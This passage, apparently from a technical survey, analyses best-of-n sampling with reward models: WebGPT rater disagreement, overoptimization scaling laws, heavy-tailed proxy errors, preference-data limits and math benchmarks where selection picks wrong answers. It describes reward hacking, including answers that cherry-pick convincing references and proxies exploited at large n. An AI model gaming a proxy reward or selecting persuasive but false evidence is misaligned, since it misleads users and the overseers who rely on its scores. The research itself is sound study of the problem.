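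Raters also disagree with each other. Two of WebGPT's contractors gave the same verdict on a pair 73% of the time, counting a neutral verdict against a non-neutral one as half an agreement. As a rough model, suppose every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which equals 0.73 when p is 0.84. If best-of-64 supplied the better answer 98.5% of the time, raters would prefer it only 83% of the time. For raters to prefer it 68% of the time, it would have to supply the better answer in only about 77% of pairs.

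On this estimate, disagreement accounts for about half of the 30-point gap. The true share may be smaller, because raters agree more often when one answer is clearly better, and a winner out of 64 should stand out more than the average answer. The effects of disagreement and small leads also can't simply be added together, since raters are most likely to disagree about close pairs.

Raters can disagree without being careless. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to compare answers and found that they often disagreed too, because they valued different qualities. The study also compared 50 of their written explanations with 50 from WebGPT's raters. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the raters 20 times. WebGPT's raters more often based their choices on conciseness or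 specific detail. The comparison is only approximate because the two groups judged different questions, but a reward model trained on the raters' verdicts would tend to learn their priorities.

The rest of the gap comes from the reward model's mistakes. Some mistakes are specific to one reward model, and selection favors answers that benefit from them. The team's second reward model does not share those mistakes and still matched human preferences at n = 64, so most of the remaining error was probably specific to the first model. This check cannot detect the raters' own errors, since both reward models learned from the same group of people. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4.

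### Model size or more samples

A developer with a fixed amount of computation per question can run a large model a few times or a small one many times. Nakano and colleagues compared these options at three model sizes and scored the answers with the second reward model. The language model and the reward model that selected its answers were always the same size, so the computation per answer grows roughly with the number of parameters times n.

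| Model | n | Parameters × n (billions) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million parameters | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 208 | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 11,200 | 3,700 |

These combinations lie on the estimated efficient frontier, meaning that no option using less compute scored higher. If the sessions are equally long, a single answer from the largest model takes slightly less compute than 16 from the middle one, but scores no better. OpenAI used the three combinations as its main systems for three levels of compute.

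Increasing n and increasing model size both have diminishing returns relative to the compute they use. Doubling the language model's parameters raised its score by roughly 0.09 points, though the trend was noisy. Doubling n takes about as much compute as doubling the size of both models, and the first few doublings raise the score much more than later ones. It is therefore better to draw some extra samples before moving to a larger model, but beyond a certain n the larger model is the better use of compute. As available compute grows, it is best to increase both.

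Later studies found similar trade-offs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that smaller models that generate more text can outperform larger ones that generate less, using the same amount of computation. The best balance depends on the task and on how well the selector works, so WebGPT's values of n won't suit every task or selector.

### Convincing answers and true answers

WebGPT's reward model scores each answer using only the question, the answer and its quotations, without the pages that the language model read but did not quote or the results of the other 63 sessions. Suppose 60 sessions find that a popular remedy does not work and four find a page that praises it. An answer from one of the four can get the highest score if its quotations look stronger, and the user will not learn what the other 60 found.

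Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages the model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that assumed the false belief was true tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical ones.

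On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of the best-of-64 system's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. This was better than GPT-3 without browsing but worse than people. In one case the selected answer asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

GopherCite's results show a large gap between support and truth. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its best-of-16 answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation supports the answer, and it would be hard to find a page stating that the drink does not make people grow wings.

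Citations may also sway people even when they don't support the claims they are attached to. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with user preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, so they do not prove that the citations influenced the votes.

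Scientists seem to judge citations differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 choices that researchers made between answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for length and content, they found that the researchers preferred fewer citations but a wider spread of sources. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points when researchers judged, and by 12.8 points when the reward model Skywork-Critic did. Best-of-n with such a model could therefore select against citations much more strongly than researchers would.

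Increasing n cannot correct an assumption that all the candidates share. Nakano and colleagues generated 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. The highest-reward answer said that there is no typical *American* wedding.

A system can also decline to answer. GopherCite, built by Menick and colleagues, replied "I don't know" when its best candidate scored below a threshold. When it attempted only about 70% of the questions, the share of its attempted answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to 90% on factual questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. This method needs scores that are comparable across questions, which ordinary best-of-n does not. The threshold also cannot filter out a false answer with a convincing quotation.

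To counter cherry-picking, Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. Another approach is to compare the evidence from all the sessions before choosing an answer. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) trained a selector that links sessions when they retrieve the same passage or document, then scores each answer using its own evidence and information from the linked sessions. On three difficult web-research tests with 16 sessions per question, the selector averaged 78.6% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Without the links, its accuracy fell to 72.7%. On easier questions, it did almost as well with eight sessions as majority voting did with 64. However, they trained the selector on questions with known correct answers, and the open-ended explanations that WebGPT wrote rarely have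 a single correct version.

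## Experiments with a simulated human judge: how quality rises and falls with n

Finding the n at which best-of-n stops improving answers takes many judgments of quality. Measuring a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points requires 625 comparisons. WebGPT's contractors spent ten minutes on each comparison, so at that rate a single point on a curve would take more than 100 hours. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this work by using a large reward model in place of people. Their experiments became the standard account of overoptimization. A study from September 2026 examined how the attainable gain depends on the amount of preference data.

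### A reward model as the judge

The judge, or gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10,000 for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the proxies were smaller than the judge, they could learn its preferences only imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model learns human preferences.

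Best-of-n then selected the answers with the highest proxy scores, and the gold model scored these winners. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference model's answers averaged 0, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over many prompts, the winners' proxy reward kept rising with n, while their gold reward rose and then fell. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* relates such declines to the economics adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

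Results for single prompts are less regular than the average. The table shows some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
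| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n sampling selects the right answer at n = 10 but no longer does by n = 30. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge.

### The formula and its peak

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-n, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

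R = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the rise turns into a fall. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers found this formula by trying out different ones on their data rather than deriving it from theory. They chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it by running best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats). The new results matched the prediction.

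The gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which gives d = α/(2β) and a gain of α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 6.25 then gives n ≈ 1,400.

| n | d | Gain in gold reward (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
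| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat around its peak. Twelve candidates give three quarters of the largest possible gain, because they reach half the peak's d, which under this formula always gives three quarters of the peak's height. Going far past the peak mostly wastes computation, since 60,000 candidates do about as well as 78.

The n at which quality peaks is hard to predict because it grows exponentially with d². If β is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the best n drops from 1,400 to about 150. If β is 0.15, it rises to about 180,000. The height of the peak changes far less, rising from 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations as β falls from 0.25 to 0.15. A developer can therefore estimate the maximum gain from best-of-n much more reliably than the n that produces it.

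### Proxy size, data and the language model

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the language model and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size.

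More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Repeating the same data hardly helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as four passes through 2,000, brought it to 0.655. The team found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

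In a comparison of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

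Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They mainly wanted to know whether combining several reward models prevents the fall. Even with a simulated judge, such measurements take a lot of computation. Generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

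### The same proxies in reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained language models by PPO against the same kind of proxy. The gold reward again rose and fell, but a different formula fitted better:

R = d(α − β log d).

The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). As in the summarization study, PPO moved much farther from the reference model than best-of-n for the same rise in gold reward, and it also moved farther for the same fall. Each PPO step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

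For this reason, KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. Best-of-n and PPO look much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score reaches a higher peak.

In these PPO runs, a KL penalty slowed the model's movement but left the gold score at any given KL divergence unchanged, so stopping the training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and the PPO formula fitted the resulting win rates well.

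### Selection on noise

The fall may occur because the top-scoring answer is often one that the proxy has overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from a bidder who has overestimated the item's value. The proxy's expected error on the top-scoring answer grows with n.

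This explains why quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls. In the Gaussian model from the first section, answers with higher proxy scores are better on average, so expected quality never falls as n grows.

Gao and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret their formula. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to random noise, and most of β to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where what the proxy learned no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and selection will eventually reach answers so long that extra length makes them worse.

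Noise alone can make quality fall if the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose half of all answers are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the proxy score is quality plus an error. A good answer scores 5 if its error is 4, and a bad one scores 5 if its error is 5. The rarer an error of 5 is relative to an error of 4, the more likely an answer that scores 5 is to be good. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is good, for four kinds of error.

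| Error | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 71% | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for good answers and 2 for bad | 67% | 45% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

Large Gaussian errors become rare so quickly that an answer with a very high score is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, each additional point of error is rarer by the same factor of e, so raising the score above 1 doesn't change the probability that the answer is good. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that an error of 10 is almost as common as one of 9, so at very high scores this probability falls back toward 50%, the same as for a random draw. If the proxy is less reliable on bad answers, the highest scores come almost entirely from bad answers,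 and best-of-n with a large n does worse than choosing at random.

Gui and colleagues prove all four patterns for quality that has an upper limit. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gaussian errors of constant size never made quality fall. Errors with quite heavy tails did, whether the proxy correlated strongly or weakly with true quality. According to the theory, errors with only slightly heavy tails eventually make quality fall too, but in the simulations it was still rising at 512 candidates.

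Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for the case where quality has no upper limit. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of quality, selecting for an ever higher proxy score raises true quality without bound. With heavy-tailed errors, average quality returns to that of the reference model. To see which case applies in practice, they had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the Starling reward model. The scores were close to Gaussian, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found none.

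Light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, so heavy tails probably do not cause the fall in these experiments. Kwa and colleagues think errors likely depend on quality in practice, which would violate the independence assumption. The last row of the table is a simple case of such dependence, and a learned preference for length is a more realistic one. Gao and colleagues' explanation of β is therefore the more plausible one, though no one has measured the errors at large n.

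### How much preference data allows

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of data that the 2022 experiments had left open. They conclude that the attainable gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the method may use. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, selecting harder gains nothing unless the developer also collects more comparisons.

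The theory assumes a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The upper bound comes from two separate arguments.

The first argument limits the gain by K. Before any data arrives, the reference model's choice has nothing to do with the rewards, so its gain is Gaussian with mean 0. A standard inequality relates the average under a new distribution to the KL divergence from the old one. Here it says that, for every positive number t,

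gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh had already proved this limit, which holds however much data the developer has.

The second argument limits the gain by M. A set of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing an unmentioned one gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every mentioned answer could do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of that many Gaussian rewards is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply at once, so the gain cannot exceed

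σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the answers. Choosing the best suitable answer from that ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when K and M are large. The same holds with noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, if M is large enough for the noise to average out.

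In this theory, the gain levels off as n grows because the comparison data is limited, but it never falls. The proof assumes a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and increasing n with such a proxy cannot reduce expected quality. Trained reward models are worse estimators, so the bound limits how high quality can peak but doesn't explain why it then declines.

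### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge

The judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Aouad and colleagues paired these answers into 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of them. For testing, the same model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

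They fitted four formulas to ten versions of the smallest proxy, each trained on a different amount of data. They measured the fit with R², where 1 is perfect.

| Formula for the peak gain | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| a + b√(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| a + b·log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| a + b√M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| a + b·M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, they do not distinguish √(log M) from log M, though log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fits significantly better, but by a small margin. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because √(log M) plotted against log M is almost a straight line between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating from one by only about 4% of its total rise.

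The design also makes the effect of M hard to interpret. Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. The theory applies only loosely, since all the test answers were new and the trained proxy had to generalize to them. The true rewards were also not quite Gaussian. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed toward low values. The formula still fits, which suggests that it does not depend on the assumptions holding exactly.

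For a developer, the main consequence is steeply diminishing returns from preference data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 11%.

### Choosing n

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in proportion to log(pM). For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so this amounts to raising n as some power of M. The theory doesn't determine which power. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper bound stops rising at an n of about 540,000, while the gain that the proof guarantees stops rising at about 1,200. No one knows the right value of p for a real dataset, and a smaller p lowers both numbers. The advice is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to raise or lower n. A reward model trained on few comparisons supports only a small n, and a developer who collects many more can raise it.

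To find an actual number, the developer has to measure. Khalaf and colleagues propose grading a sample of answers once with a trusted judge, such as a larger reward model that would be too slow for daily use. Let r(u) be the average grade of answers at rank u by proxy score, where u runs from 0 to 1. The average quality of best-of-n is then the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. Setting its derivative to zero gives

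∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

which a computer can easily solve for n. They tried the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, using proxies with 44 million parameters. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, the method found the best n. Some proxies ran against the gold reward from the start, and then the best choice is to use the reference model's answers without selection.

The solution is the best n only if the quality curve has a single peak. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve can have at most as many turning points as r(u). Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it never has more than one, whatever the true reward, is too strong. If r(u) rises to one peak and then falls, the quality curve has at most one peak, and a developer can raise n gradually and stop when quality no longer improves. But if r(u) has several turning points, quality may dip early and then recover.

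Gao and colleagues' curves suggest choosing an n well below the estimated peak. The curve is so flat near the peak that a much smaller n loses little quality and saves most of the computation. It also leaves a margin in case the true peak is at a smaller n than the one estimated with the judge.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold reward model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work. The WebGPT experiments suggested that human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs. If the gold model and the proxy both make this mistake, selection exploits it and raises the gold score, which the experiment records as an improvement. They are likely to share mistakes because the gold model and the proxies all came from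 the GPT-3 family. True quality may therefore peak at a smaller n than the simulation indicates.

A judge can also become unreliable on the answers that optimization produces. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by users' votes. On new pairs of human-written stories, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They caution that this is weak evidence of how well it judges stories from a model trained against a proxy. Their central finding was that proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than proxies that answered at once, but usually trained worse writers. A check of the results with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

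People are also less consistent than a reward model, and this changes the results. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of preference labels: paid annotators, GPT-4 with a single prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators whose labels the researchers flipped a quarter of the time. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, but it was more consistent. Its verdicts differed from the majority of its own repeated verdicts about 10% of the time, while a person's differed from the majority of other people's about 35% of the time.

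With human labels, quality rose and then fell as optimization increased, and the noisy pool reproduced this. With GPT-4's consistent labels, quality didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO. People instead ranked PPO higher, preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to overoptimize. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from perfectly consistent labels and quality still fell. But a consistent judge can hide the fall or move it to a larger n. In the human experiment, best-of-16 also won 51% of the time, so people saw no improvement from the other 1,008 candidates.

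## Mathematics problems: when more samples pick worse answers

A simulated judge can share the reward model's mistakes, and human judges disagree with each other. Mathematics problems avoid both difficulties because a program can compare an answer with the known solution. The gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is the accuracy. With some reward models, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured with a simulated judge, while with others it keeps improving at every n tried.

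### The same answers with two reward models

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 school math word problems. Three small language models each wrote 512 answers to each of the 1,319 test problems. Two reward models scored the answers: OASST, from the Open Assistant project, with 1.4 billion parameters, and a Skywork model with 1.7 billion.

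With OASST, the selected answer's average score kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B the best n was 1, so any selection lowered accuracy. For the other two models the best n was between 1 and 256, and it raised Gemma's accuracy by at least 4.8 percentage points and Llama's by at least 0.3. The table shows how best-of-256 changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single answer.

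| Language model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

Both columns use the same pools of answers, so the losses come from the reward model. Choosing the best n can't make up for a poor reward model. For Qwen with OASST, choosing the best n only avoids the loss of 1.5 points, whereas switching to Skywork gains 3.1.

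Losses of this kind may be uncommon with recent reward models. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to generate 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount with any of them on either dataset, up to n = 256.

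The one clear failure occurred when a reward model from the Tulu family scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and dropped 6 points by n = 256. When the researchers kept the usual question-and-answer format but masked the question, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and the later drop was too small to be significant. Since the question was missing in both cases, the unfamiliar format probably caused much of the 6-point drop.

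### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains both outcomes by separating the candidates into correct and wrong answers. If the language model solves a problem with probability p, n candidates contain about np correct answers and n(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest among the wrong ones. As n grows, both maximums rise, and accuracy depends on which rises faster.

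The first step, from one candidate to two, depends on typical scores. Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 succeeds if both candidates are correct, which has probability p², or if just one is correct and it scores higher, which has probability 2p(1−p)q. Subtracting the original accuracy p leaves a change of

p(1−p)(2q − 1).

Accuracy therefore rises at first if q is more than one half. For very large n, only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. If the scores in each group are Gaussian, q exceeds one half when correct answers have the higher mean, but as n grows, the top-scoring answer eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. The means determine which group it comes from only if the standard deviations are equal.

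The two conditions combine to give four patterns. The last column shows how often each combination of means and spreads occurred in the data Yano and colleagues collected.

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% | 18% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | 1% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
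| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% | 10% |

Khalaf and colleagues had already described the same four shapes for rewards of any kind, and called the rare second one "reward grokking". The newer paper adds a way to predict the shape from two means and two spreads.

### The turnover formula

In the third pattern, the wrong answers' best score starts lower and rises faster. To estimate where it catches up, Yano and colleagues use the approximation that the highest of n Gaussian scores is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Write μc and σc for the mean and spread of correct answers' scores, and μw and σw for those of wrong answers. The two best scores are level when

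μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the turnover point:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones. If the wrong answers' spread is larger by 0.5, then n* = e² ≈ 7. If it is larger by 0.3, n* is about 260, and if it is larger by 0.2, about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spreads can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

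Yano and colleagues point out that the turnover point marks roughly where the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one. It is not the best n, because accuracy may have peaked at a much smaller n. The formula also leaves out p. The table gives accuracies, computed by numerical integration, for a problem that the language model solves half the time. Correct answers' scores have mean 1 and spread 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0.

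| Spread of wrong answers' scores | n* | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 50% | 64% | 61% | 50% | 35% |
| 1.3 | 259 | 50% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 64% |

In the first row, accuracy peaks at an n of about 5, close to n*. In the second row, it peaks at about 16, far below the n* of 259. In that row, a score of about 2.4 is the strongest evidence that an answer is correct. Above that score, wrong answers become relatively more common again, and the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is usually above it. In the paper's own simulations, n* agreed well with the best n, but in general it is safer to treat n* as a rough upper limit.

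### What real scores look like

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems come from GSM8K, the MATH competition set, a formal-proof test and a programming contest. They scored the answers with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2.

On 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's answers to GSM8K problems, all six reward models scored correct answers higher on average, and their scores for wrong answers were more spread out. Applied to the averages, the formula puts the turnover point n* at about 22 for RAMO and about 280 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, n* is so large that accuracy would never turn down in practice. These figures only illustrate the range, because each problem has its own score distributions.

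The paper lists accuracy over all problems for four of the reward models, and it rises at every step from n = 32 to n = 8,192. The 71% in the earlier table therefore does not mean that best-of-n usually does harm at large n. With the smallest Skywork model, overall accuracy rises from 32.6% to 37.3%. On the problems where the researchers found reward hacking, the same model's accuracy falls from 15.8% to 3.7%, but gains on other problems outweigh these losses in the overall average.

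Part of the explanation is that n* is often larger than any n the experiment reached. Another part is that the scores are not very Gaussian. In a statistical test on one set of MATH answers, a Gaussian acceptably fit the smallest Skywork model's scores for only 45% of the groups of correct answers and 23% of the groups of wrong ones. On GSM8K, wrong answers' scores had a longer lower tail than upper tail with all six reward models. Some of their extra spread therefore comes from very bad answers with very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. A formula that uses only the standard deviation does not distinguish this spread from spread at the top, so it probably exaggerates how often accuracy will fall.

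### How far selection is from perfect

No selector can do better than oracle selection, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. If each candidate is correct with probability p, oracle selection fails only when all n are wrong, which has probability (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Doubling n squares this probability. For a problem the language model solves 5% of the time, the failure rate is 0.6% with 100 candidates and 0.004% with 200.

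An imperfect selector improves far more slowly even when the correct answers have the better upper tail. Extra candidates bring more correct answers, but they also bring more wrong ones, whose best score keeps rising. For Gaussian scores, Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate shrinks roughly like

n^−(r² − 1), where r = σc/σw,

apart from factors that change more slowly. This is polynomial improvement, in contrast to the oracle's exponential improvement. If correct answers have a spread 20% larger than wrong ones, the exponent is 0.44. Ten times as many candidates then reduce the failure rate to about 36% of what it was, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 190 times as many. If the spreads are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, failures still become rarer, but more slowly than any power of n.

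On the real answers, the gap between oracle selection and the reward models often widened as n grew. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among many candidates therefore poorly predicts how well best-of-n will perform. A model may solve nearly every problem at least once in 10,000 attempts while the reward model fails to find most of those solutions.

### Setting n with a fully labeled sample

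HedgeTune, a rank-based procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, locates the peak directly, but it needs a true reward for every answer in the sample, which here means a label saying whether the answer is correct. For plain best-of-n, the pool calculation from the WebGPT paper finds the same peak from the same labels, as long as the peak lies within the pool size.

HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. The first, soft best-of-n, draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's reward model score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer can keep a large n and lower λ so that the choice depends less on the reward model.

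Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one Reddit summarization prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at the same n, once n reached about 50. Ordinary best-of-n was already past its peak by then, so using fewer candidates would also have produced part of the gain.

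The second variant, best-of-Poisson, makes the number of candidates random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The highest rank is below u if the guaranteed candidate and all the others rank below u, which has probability u·e^(−μ(1−u)). Since μ can be any positive number, a developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously, whereas n must be a whole number.

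The main reason for proposing Best-of-Poisson is that it comes very close to the theoretical optimum, the distribution with the smallest KL divergence for a given average reward. With reward measured by rank, its divergence was never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum. Ordinary best-of-n is also close to the optimum. Best-of-4 reaches an average rank of 0.8 at 0.64 nats, and the minimum for that rank is 0.62. Best-of-Poisson needs about 4.7 candidates on average to reach the same rank, so it has slightly lower divergence but requires more computation.

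### Stopping early without labels

In a live system nobody knows which candidates are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore try to infer the two groups from the scores alone. Their method generates candidates one after another and does the following for each problem:

1. After at least 32 candidates, fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores seen so far.
2. Treat the group with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
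3. If the lower group has the larger spread, calculate n* from the fitted means and spreads.
4. Stop once the number of candidates reaches n*, and return the one with the highest score.

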